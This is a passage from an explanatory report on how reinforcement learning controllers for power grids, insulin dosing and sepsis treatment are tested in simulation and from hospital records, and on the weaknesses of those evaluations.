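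The full system earned its perfect score over runs of 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. In the tests by Marchesini and colleagues, which forced no such outage, a controller that did nothing kept the same small grid running for about 1,450 steps on average. Malik's policies could only disconnect a line or do nothing, so a policy that had learned to do nothing most of the time might score well, and the paper has no do-nothing baseline to rule this out. Twenty successes in a row are also consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

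Malik then tested the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. The full system again survived all 200 steps, but so did the plain policy, which had neither hierarchy nor shield. Their peak loadings were also almost the same, at 87% and 88%. This test therefore provides no evidence that the shield made the transfer safer. The paper describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, whereas the 59-line grid in *RL2Grid* has 36 substations.

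### Where simulated grids differ from real ones

Engineers can measure much of the sim-to-real gap before giving a controller any authority.

| Gap | Usual treatment in simulation | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | Line data are exact | Compare predicted voltages and flows with meter records, then test the policy across the errors found |
| Changing topology | Few layouts or chosen outages | Replay recorded switching, keeping some layouts out of training |
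| Fast dynamics | The grid settles at once | Repeat the policy's actions in a simulator that resolves milliseconds, checked against recordings of real disturbances |
| Missing or false measurements | Readings are complete and correct | Replay archived readings with their gaps and stuck meters |
| Communication delay | None | Time-stamp messages between meters, controller and equipment, then add the measured delays |
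| Actuator faults | Every command works | Take failure rates from maintenance records and make simulated commands fail as often |
| Synthetic load data | A program generates demand and weather | Compare with recorded demand and generation, above all on extreme days |
| N-1 security | Occasional random outages | Simulate the loss of each component at every step and count the steps that pass |
| Operators' behaviour | Nobody intervenes | Run the controller in shadow mode and in training simulators with staff, recording where they disagree |

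Fast dynamics may be the largest of these gaps. Marchesini and colleagues say that their benchmark, *RL2Grid*, omits rapid transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection equipment. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) likewise describes research on learning-based grid switching as steady-state work. The 24-second Iberian collapse was shorter than one Grid2Op step. *RL2Grid* also leaves voltage and reactive power out of what the controller observes, so a policy trained on it would not have seen the voltage problem that brought the Iberian grid down.

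Surviving random outages is weak evidence of N-1 security. In the 2026 competition, the opponent could attack only 22 of the 186 lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller faced about three attacks a week when it did not open lines to prevent them. A full N-1 check would simulate the loss of each line at every step, or about 375,000 cases a week. A controller could survive three attacks while leaving the grid one failure from collapse for most of the week, and its score would not reflect that risk.

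A controller can use outdated information for a long time without anyone noticing. A programming mismatch on the competition's platform caused the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues to keep calculating some effects of its actions from the grid's initial layout, even after lines had opened. It still completed 189 weeks, perhaps because it checked candidate actions in a full simulation before acting. A policy without that check would have been less protected from this error.

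Delayed readings can make a controller repeat a good correction and cause a new violation. Suppose the voltage is 1.08 and the controller lowers it by 0.07, to 1.01. If the next reading arrives late and still shows 1.08, the controller makes the same correction again, and the voltage falls to 0.94, below the lower limit. Controllers that fix everything in one large step, as in the ISO New England study, are most at risk.

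Tests of measurement faults have mostly covered random noise, which is easier to handle than persistent error. In Hoppe's study, realistic random noise barely changed the result, and the controller still removed 98.8% of the violations. But that noise varies between readings and averages out to zero. A meter stuck at yesterday's value, or a control-room display that has stopped updating without warning, as in Ohio in 2003, gives a controller errors in the same direction every time.

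RTE has published a data set covering the whole French transmission grid, including three years of changes to its layout. Researchers could use it to test how policies handle real switching. According to LF Energy, the data set omits how much power enters and leaves the grid at each point. Participants in a competition that began in September 2026 are asked to reconstruct those figures. Policies trained on the resulting data would be trained on a real network, but demand and generation would still be partly synthetic.

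Operators are the hardest part of a power grid to simulate. *RL2Grid* notes that staff do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating, whereas the simulator disconnects an overheated line after a delay. Real substations also cannot connect every item to every busbar, so a policy may depend on connections that the equipment does not allow. Companies also differ in whether they plan switching and generation together. A policy trained to act alone could work against an operator who is fixing the same overload by other means.

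### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

Engineers can close some of these gaps in a laboratory by connecting real devices to a simulated grid. In a power hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer solves the grid model in real time and an amplifier applies the calculated voltage to the device. Sensors measure the device's response and feed it back into the simulation, which updates the voltage.

Bokker, Schlachter and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment*, tested a reinforcement learning algorithm at the German Aerospace Center on a converter, a device that connects solar panels or batteries to the grid. They first established the limits of the set-up and measured how far it deviated from a software-only model. The algorithm then adjusted how much reactive power the converter supplied or absorbed. Although conditions were harder than in software,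 it controlled the voltage at the converter's connection point in a simulated low-voltage grid.

Such a test includes the device's real delays, imperfect response to commands and sensor noise. Engineers can also freeze a sensor or cut a communication link without endangering anyone. The rest of the grid is still simulated, so any errors in the model's line data and demand remain. The amplifier adds a delay, so some of the extra difficulty may come from the laboratory setup. Testing one converter also cannot show what happens when thousands running the same policy respond to the same voltage rise.

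Hoppe and colleagues propose hardware-in-the-loop experiments as a next step, to test their controller under communication delays. Real equipment runs in real time, so one test rig can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. Supporting a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would take 30 million failure-free hours. The rig is therefore better used to test deliberately chosen faults than to wait for rare ones.

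## Experiments on simulated patients

Insulin dosing, unlike grid control, has a simulator that a regulator accepts for one specific step in testing. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built it, and many studies of reinforcement learning for insulin dosing use it or a copy of it. Learned controllers often keep virtual patients' glucose in range better than the controllers they are compared with. But some of those controllers are weak, and learned policies tend to do worse on virtual patients they were not trained on.

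### The UVA/Padova simulator

The simulator calculates how glucose and insulin move between parts of the body. In the model that Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe, the amount of glucose in the blood, G_p, changes at the rate

dG_p/dt = EGP + Ra − U_ii − E − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

EGP is the liver's glucose production, Ra is glucose arriving from food, U_ii is the steady consumption of the brain and red blood cells, and E is loss through the kidneys. The equation's last two terms describe the exchange of glucose with tissues such as muscle and fat, which hold an amount G_t and use more of it when insulin is present. Insulin also reduces the liver's production. Both effects lag behind the insulin level in the blood, and insulin from a pump must first be absorbed into the blood from under the skin. The simulator reproduces this delay,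 which makes dosing difficult.

A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's parameters. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the original version had 26 free parameters and 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Separate models simulate the glucose sensor's errors and how the pump works. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that a day of closed-loop control takes less than two seconds to simulate.

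The first virtual patients were only loosely based on people with diabetes. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that the developers had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without the disease. The developers shifted the averages to represent type 1 diabetes but kept the spread from the healthy adults, then shifted the averages again for adolescents and children.

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop insulin controllers. That April it permitted a human trial, relying only on simulation results. Neither decision approved a controller, and Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since used animal experiments to design these algorithms. Some researchers still test them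 on animals, however, and *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulation cannot cover every disturbance a real device will meet.

Many reinforcement learning papers describe their test bed as "FDA-approved" although they use simglucose, a free Python copy of the simulator's 2008 version with 30 virtual patients. According to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, the copy is more practical because the proprietary version restricts algorithms to one commercial software package. But the 2008 version underestimated low glucose, and *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* attributes the 2013 revision to this flaw. A controller tested on simglucose may therefore look safer than it is.

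### How well simulation has predicted human trials

The best evidence for the simulator comes from conventional controllers. In 2008 and 2009, hospitals in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier tried a model predictive controller that its developers had designed using only the 300 virtual patients. Twenty adults each spent one night with the controller and another dosing their own insulin under a doctor's supervision. Kovatchev and others reported in 2010 that overnight episodes of low glucose fell from 23 to 5 with the controller, and that the share of the night with glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%.

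This trial shows that a controller designed in simulation can work in people, but its roughly 290 hours of automated dosing were too few to reveal rare failures. It also does not show that simulated percentages are accurate. A 2014 study by the simulator's developers tested this more directly. It compared the 2013 version with 96 glucose traces recorded after meals in 24 people with type 1 diabetes and found a good match.

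That match covers the hours after a meal. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, extended the simulator's stated validity from one meal to one day. A simulated week or month goes beyond what the developers claim.

Success with conventional controllers may not carry over to learned ones. Engineers usually adjust a handful of settings in a conventional controller, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts thousands of network weights over years of simulated time. This gives a learned policy far more opportunity to exploit errors in the simulator, and the result would look like good control in a test on the same simulator.

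### Results for learned controllers

*An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), an early study, trained a policy to adjust the standard formula for a mealtime dose. The formula adds insulin for the food and for high glucose, then subtracts insulin that is still active. The policy could scale each of these three terms by between 0.2 and 2. Compared with the unmodified formula, it raised time in range from 74.1% to 80.9% in 10 virtual adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% in 10 virtual adolescents, and it reduced low glucose in both groups. The wearer still had to estimate the carbohydrates in each meal.

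A more recent closed-loop controller shows why time in range is not enough. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with glucose forecasts. It reports that virtual patients spent 83.75% of the time in range, 6 to 8 percentage points more than with a PID controller or a predictive controller. But they also spent 8.83% of the time, or just over two hours a day, below 70 mg/dL, and the consensus limit is 4%.

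The paper presents this as a 60% reduction in low glucose, which implies that the comparison controllers left patients below 70 mg/dL about 22% of the time. Older users of the PID-controlled MiniMed 780G spend an average of 0.9% of their time below that level. Either the simulated scenario was unusually harsh or the comparison controllers were badly tuned, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how the new controller would compare with a commercial pump.

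### A controller with a safety limiter

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO with model predictive control. At each step, PPO proposes a dose, and a neural network forecasts its effect on glucose. The program simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes and discards any in which the forecast crosses a danger threshold. It then gives the first dose of the remaining sequence with the highest reward. The paper gives the lower threshold as 54 mg/dL in some passages and 70 mg/dL in another.

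If every sequence looks unsafe, the safety limiter multiplies PPO's dose by a factor that depends on the current glucose level, whether glucose is rising or falling, and the time of day. The factor is smaller late in the evening and after midnight, and it is zero if glucose is below 54 mg/dL.

This gives the controller a fallback when its search fails, but the design accounts too little for insulin's delayed effect. The forecasts cover only 30 minutes, and the limiter's formula has no term for active insulin. In the daytime, if glucose is above about 113 mg/dL and rising, the limiter's factor is greater than one, so it increases the dose even if earlier insulin has yet to act.

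Huang and colleagues tested the system on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children for 100 simulated days each. They compared it with PPO alone and with basal-bolus therapy, which combines steady background insulin with calculated doses at meals.

| Group and method | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Above 250 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, basal-bolus | 69.85% | 0.95% | 5.01% |
| Adults, PPO | 69.97% | 1.43% | 2.85% |
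| Adults, hybrid with limiter | 72.51% | 1.62% | 1.63% |
| Children, basal-bolus | 66.47% | 7.95% | 4.62% |
| Children, PPO | 53.17% | 3.51% | 17.93% |
| Children, hybrid with limiter | 55.21% | 3.21% | 15.76% |

The adults' gain came from less high glucose, while low glucose increased slightly. In children, the hybrid reduced low glucose compared with basal-bolus therapy but more than tripled the time above 250 mg/dL. The learned controllers had the harder task because they received no meal information, while basal-bolus therapy received each meal's carbohydrate content 20 minutes in advance. Even so, an approved automated system would be a more relevant comparison.

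The adult result is also less certain than it looks. The shares of time in the five glucose ranges should total 100%, but they total 103.5% for basal-bolus therapy and 98% for the hybrid. These errors are about as large as the hybrid's lead. In a further test on one virtual adult who ate random snacks, the paper reports that the hybrid's time below range was 20.56%, or nearly five hours a day. This is probably mislabeled time above range, but the difference is critical for a safety result.

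The limiter's separate effect is unknown because Huang and colleagues added it together with the predictive controller. The combination clearly helped PPO learn faster, which would mean fewer bad doses during training. But the safety checks start only once the forecasts are accurate enough, so they do not cover the earliest doses. Each policy also trained on its own patient for 400,000 steps, equivalent to 3.8 years of dosing.

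### Policies on unfamiliar patients

A policy trained and tested on one virtual patient may fail on another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using their own simulator, which builds on the UVA/Padova equations and also covers type 2 diabetes. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning methods on one virtual patient from each group and tested them on nine others. The policies recommended mealtime insulin and food, while background insulin stayed fixed.

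The safety targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. The index penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patients, but none of them met either on the new patients. CPO's time in range, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth method, PCPO, performed badly on both groups of patients.

Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient because data on real patients are scarce. This is a severe test, and training on a wider range of patients might narrow the gap. Still, the result shows that meeting a cost limit during training gives little assurance that the limit will hold for a patient whose body responds differently.

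Kwon and colleagues then added a run-time shield that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead and adapts its forecasts to each patient. It penalises doses that it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit. Below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. For type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose from 77.5% to 85.6%. For people with type 2 diabetes who did not use a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range but made glucose more variable.

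The shield's mathematical guarantee applies to doses that pass the check, if the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than the margin. But the shield only lowers the probability of doses that fail the check, so the policy can still choose one. The shield also switches off its forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where they caused too many unnecessary corrections. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

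### What virtual patients leave out

The 2013 version of the simulator discards the most unusual combinations of parameters to remove implausible virtual patients. Some real people may have such combinations, and a standard dose may be most dangerous for them. A small sample can also miss unusual patients. If one person in 20 responds to insulin in a way that a controller can't handle, a random sample of ten virtual adults has a 60% chance of including no such person.

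A person's sensitivity to insulin changes over the day, and many people's glucose rises before they wake. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The later version described by Visentin and colleagues includes these daily changes, but researchers still use older ones. For example, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses the commercial release, which has 33 virtual patients and no daily rhythm. Changes over weeks, such as those of the menstrual cycle, need separate tests.

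An infection can sharply raise the need for insulin, while exercise can lower glucose within minutes and increase sensitivity to insulin for many hours afterwards. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model physical activity, so its experiments used a different virtual population, based on data from 20 people who had exercised under observation.

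A simulator can easily include unannounced meals, but predicting how people will respond to an insulin pump is harder. Someone who trusts the pump may stop announcing snacks, while someone who finds it too cautious may enter food they haven't eaten to get more insulin. Kwon and colleagues include patients who do not always follow recommendations, but a realistic test would also let patients' habits change with experience. Simulated patients also keep eating on schedule at glucose levels that would leave a real person confused or unconscious.

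**Sensors and infusion sets.** The original simulator reproduces the delay, calibration error and noise of three early sensors. It was not designed to reproduce a manufacturing fault like the one that made some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors read too low. The pump model includes delayed absorption but not a blocked tube. When a tube is blocked, the controller can count insulin that never reached the body as active, so a safety limit on active insulin would keep withholding doses as glucose rose.

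Developers can add many of these problems to a simulator. To simulate a blocked tube, they can record each dose as delivered while giving the virtual patient no insulin. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes similar tests of sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and lost communication on a separate simulator from Cambridge University. A second simulator is also useful because a policy that trains on one and fails on the other has probably learned something true only of the first. Results for the worst-affected patient would be more informative than an average over ten.

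### Sepsis and ventilation

Sepsis has no simulator as well validated as the glucose model. The glucose model predicts one quantity that sensors measure every few minutes, and researchers can check it by giving volunteers a known meal and insulin dose. A sepsis model would have to predict how an infection, several failing organs and many treatments interact over days, and researchers cannot deliberately treat patients poorly to check it. Lung models can predict how a change in ventilator pressure affects oxygen levels over minutes, but they are much less able to predict lung damage or survival.

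Researchers have therefore relied on hospital records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on existing data. Three studies tested the policy in people, two tested it in a simulator, and the other 45 only estimated its performance from past records.

Frost and colleagues used the insulin simulator to test the effect of the four-hour blocks common in sepsis research. They generated records from 30 virtual patients, for whom a trained policy acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular times. Policies that learned from four-hour blocks did worse than this simulated clinician. Yet estimates from records grouped into two- or four-hour blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Estimates from records with the original timings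 were reasonably accurate.

The size of the error may differ in sepsis, partly because real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, whereas the simulated decision times were random. But the experiment shows how a good simulator in one area can help research in areas that lack one, because researchers can test their evaluation methods on simulated insulin dosing, where they can also run the policy and observe the results.

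For sepsis and ventilation, simple simulators can still catch software errors, such as a dose above a fixed cap or a bad response to missing data, but they cannot show whether a policy saves lives. A hospital could estimate the policy's performance from records, then run it in shadow mode to see where its recommendations differ from clinicians' decisions. This would not show what would have happened if the clinicians had followed those recommendations, so the first test of them has to be on real patients, with a clinician who can refuse each one.

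## Estimates from hospital records

Because there is no good simulator for sepsis, most researchers work from records of how clinicians treated past patients. They can train a policy on some of these records and use the rest to estimate how patients would have fared under it. This estimation is called off-policy evaluation because the records come from decisions that the new policy did not make.

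Evaluating a policy from hospital records puts nobody at risk and can draw on tens of thousands of patients. But when the policy would have treated a patient differently than the doctors did, nobody knows what would have happened. The estimate has to rely on other patients who received the treatment the policy would have chosen, and they may have differed in ways that affected their survival.

### Importance sampling

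The most common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Suppose a record covers T decisions. At decision t the patient was in state s_t and the clinicians took action a_t. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and b(a|s) the probability that clinicians do. The weight of the record is the product

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

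If R is the total reward in a record and there are n records, importance sampling estimates the value of the policy as

(1/n) Σ wR

If the policy would choose a treatment twice as often as clinicians did, each patient who received it counts double. The estimate is right on average as long as the probabilities are correct and clinicians sometimes took every action the policy might take. But a single estimate can be far off, because a few records may have enormous weights. Weighted importance sampling reduces this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights:

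Σ wR / Σ w

The result is an average of real outcomes, so it stays within the range that patients experienced. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe this estimate as biased but consistent, meaning the bias disappears as records accumulate. They also explain doubly robust estimates, which start from a model's prediction of the outcome and use the weighted records to correct it.

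All these methods except pure modelling need b, but nobody knows the exact probability that a clinician would have given a certain dose, so researchers estimate it from the same records. If the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4, each ratio is 25% too large, and after ten such decisions the weight is more than nine times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies between patients.

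### How few records remain

The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal, it equals the number of records. Four records with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 7 have an effective sample size of 10²/52, or about 1.9, because one patient has 70% of the total weight.

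The number of usable records falls quickly as treatments get longer. A dataset might have 14,000 records, about as many as Yu and Huang used, with ten decisions in each. If the new policy picks a single action at each decision, and clinicians picked the same one half the time, the share of records that agree throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. That leaves about 14 patients, because every other record has a weight of zero. If three of the 14 died, the estimated mortality would be 21%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 51%. If clinicians had agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 4,900 records would remain.

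Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss on real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under their learned policy. The researchers call this count the effective sample size, although the formula above can give a lower figure. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the policy's actions fewer chances to differ from the clinicians'. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

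With so few patients, the estimates were poor. Rewards ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, yet the unweighted methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. A purely model-based estimate looked more stable but valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be about half as long as the actual ones. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the clinicians, but the model's overestimates had partly inflated it. When Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without the model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared.

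Under that last method, the best policy appeared to be never giving any patient fluids or vasopressors. The only records that match such a policy belong to patients who needed neither, and most of those patients survived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same example as a reason for omitting off-policy evaluation.

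### Hidden confounding

A large effective sample size would not solve the problem of confounding, in which something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Clinicians give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Consider 1,000 invented patients and a drug that reduces deaths by a fifth:

| Condition | Treatment | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 160 (40%) |
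| Severe | No drug | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Mild | No drug | 400 | 40 (10%) |

If the records include severity, importance sampling correctly estimates that 24% of patients would die if everyone received the drug and 30% if nobody did. If severity is missing, all the patients look alike, and clinicians seem to have treated half of them at random. The estimates then become 34% with the drug and 18% without it, so a drug that reduces deaths appears to increase them. Even a million records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimates.

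Hospital databases omit much of what clinicians notice at the bedside, such as how a patient looks or whether a surgeon has drained the source of an infection. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge.

Simplifying the records can hide a confounder they contain. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy that treated everyone in a group alike. When they repeated this with the same patients and learning method but different random starting points for the sorting, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Long time steps also cause errors. In insulin simulations by Frost and colleagues, grouping the records into blocks of time inflated the estimates.

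Researchers can calculate how much hidden confounding it would take to change a result. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lets the probability of each next state differ from the recorded one by up to a factor Λ, then estimates the policy's value in the worst case. On a simple sepsis simulator, one version of the estimate fell from 0.53 with Λ at 1, which assumes no hidden confounding, to 0.34 with Λ at 4. Researchers can't determine from the records which Λ is realistic, so clinicians would have to judge that.

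### Choosing the reward

Survival provides only one reward, and it comes late, so many researchers add smaller rewards for signs of improvement, such as better oxygen levels. They must then decide how large to make each one.

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested how much performance estimates depend on the reward's balance between short-term improvement and final outcome. They used records from 1,118 intensive care admissions of people with COVID-19 to learn settings for ventilator pressure and oxygen. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 had good estimated performance, but 44% of those no longer did when the team changed the balance in the reward used for evaluation. A policy that passes under every balance is less dependent on one arbitrary number, but the test can't detect confounding, which affects all the estimates. The team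 also limited how far a policy could move from the current settings, usually to one step up or down in pressure or oxygen.

Such estimates can sound confident, as they did for VentAI, an earlier ventilator policy. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) estimated its return at 83.3, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. They also presented two patients who had died, so the clinicians' treatment received a reward of −100 in each case. VentAI's settings scored +96 and +98 for the same patients, but those scores can only be predictions, because neither patient received the settings.

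### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues brought this kind of research to wide attention in 2018 with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed a policy, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others. Every four hours, it assigned a patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

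Weighted importance sampling gave an estimated value of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. If discounting is ignored, that is equivalent to cutting deaths from about 22% to 8%. This would be an extraordinary gain, since according to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce mortality from the disease. The policy used less fluid than clinicians and gave vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians.

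Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the AI Clinician, showed how weak this kind of evidence is. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three plots had the same U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, so their doses are far from almost any recommendation.

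Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's figures, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They then built their own version of the AI Clinician, which for hours recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They also argued that averaging data over four-hour blocks can reverse cause and effect. If blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the average may look normal, and the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

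In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also objected that the one case shown was unusual. These are good reasons not to attribute the re-creation's behavior to the original policy.

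Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only patients healthy enough to need no drugs, and that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressors than clinicians did. That explains the no-drug policy's score, but it also confirms that the method can rank a dangerous policy above real doctors. A different selection of patients might still have raised the AI Clinician's score.

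Komorowski and colleagues added that the policy avoided rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment. That is enough to study one decision but not a long sequence, because if clinicians agree with each recommendation 5% of the time, only about one record in 8,000 will match three recommendations in a row.

### Checking for hazardous doses

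Some of the same researchers later tested the AI Clinician without relying on survival estimates. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used medical literature and expert opinion to define four dangerous combinations of condition and treatment. They then counted how often clinicians and the policy chose those treatments under those conditions across 984,269 decision points.

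| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

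Clinicians made these choices 21,489 times and the original AI Clinician 20,079 times, about 6% fewer. The policy did better in three of the scenarios, but the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe choice, which reduced the count to 18,929, or 12% below the clinicians.

The test is useful because researchers can check a recommendation against a rule without knowing what would have happened next. However, its results are only reliable if the rules are sound. Clinicians left more than half of the cases of low blood pressure untreated, often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some of those "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate and reasonable. A penalty also only discourages an action, and after retraining the policy still made nearly 19,000 choices that its developers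 had defined as hazardous. A run-time safeguard could have blocked all of them.

Festor and colleagues also estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the clinicians' policy. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these values would mean that almost everyone survived under the original policy and half the patients died under the clinicians. Neither is believable, so the counts of hazardous doses are much better evidence than the estimated values.

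Expert ratings provide another check. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses both an estimated policy value and experts' scores for the possible treatments in each case. Experts can be wrong too, but their scores don't become less reliable just because few patients in the records received a treatment.

### OVISS

The most thorough recent study of this kind covers a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and clinicians may add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (JAMA, 2025), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it.

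The team developed its rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule determined from the patient's condition whether to start vasopressin. The team evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three external datasets covering 227 hospitals.

In the external data, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started the drug a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The rule's estimated advantage over clinicians, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 reward points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In the smaller California test group, the advantage was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

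Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated the mortality result differently. They compared hours when clinicians' decisions agreed with the rule to hours when they did not, weighting the data to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so this does not mean 19% fewer deaths. Agreement was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, with an odds ratio of 0.47, while the odds of needing a ventilator were unchanged.

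Agreement here includes hours when the rule did not recommend starting vasopressin and clinicians did not start it, as well as hours when the rule recommended starting it and they did. But of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

**The E-value.** To show how easily a hidden confounder could explain the mortality result, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46. The standard formula first converts the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root, because death is common in these patients. That gives √0.81 = 0.90, whose inverse is 1.11, and then

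E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival 1.46 times as likely could therefore produce the whole result. The same formula gives 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, so a weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically uncertain. Prompt, effective antibiotics could plausibly be such a factor if the teams that give them quickly also tend to start vasopressin early.

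### Objections to OVISS

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, used OVISS to teach clinicians how to assess such studies. One of their main concerns is the reward, and they warn that small rewards repeated over many hours can outweigh the penalty for death. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review on a critical-care website, a death subtracted 20 points, each hour of survival added one, and improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measures added between one and three.

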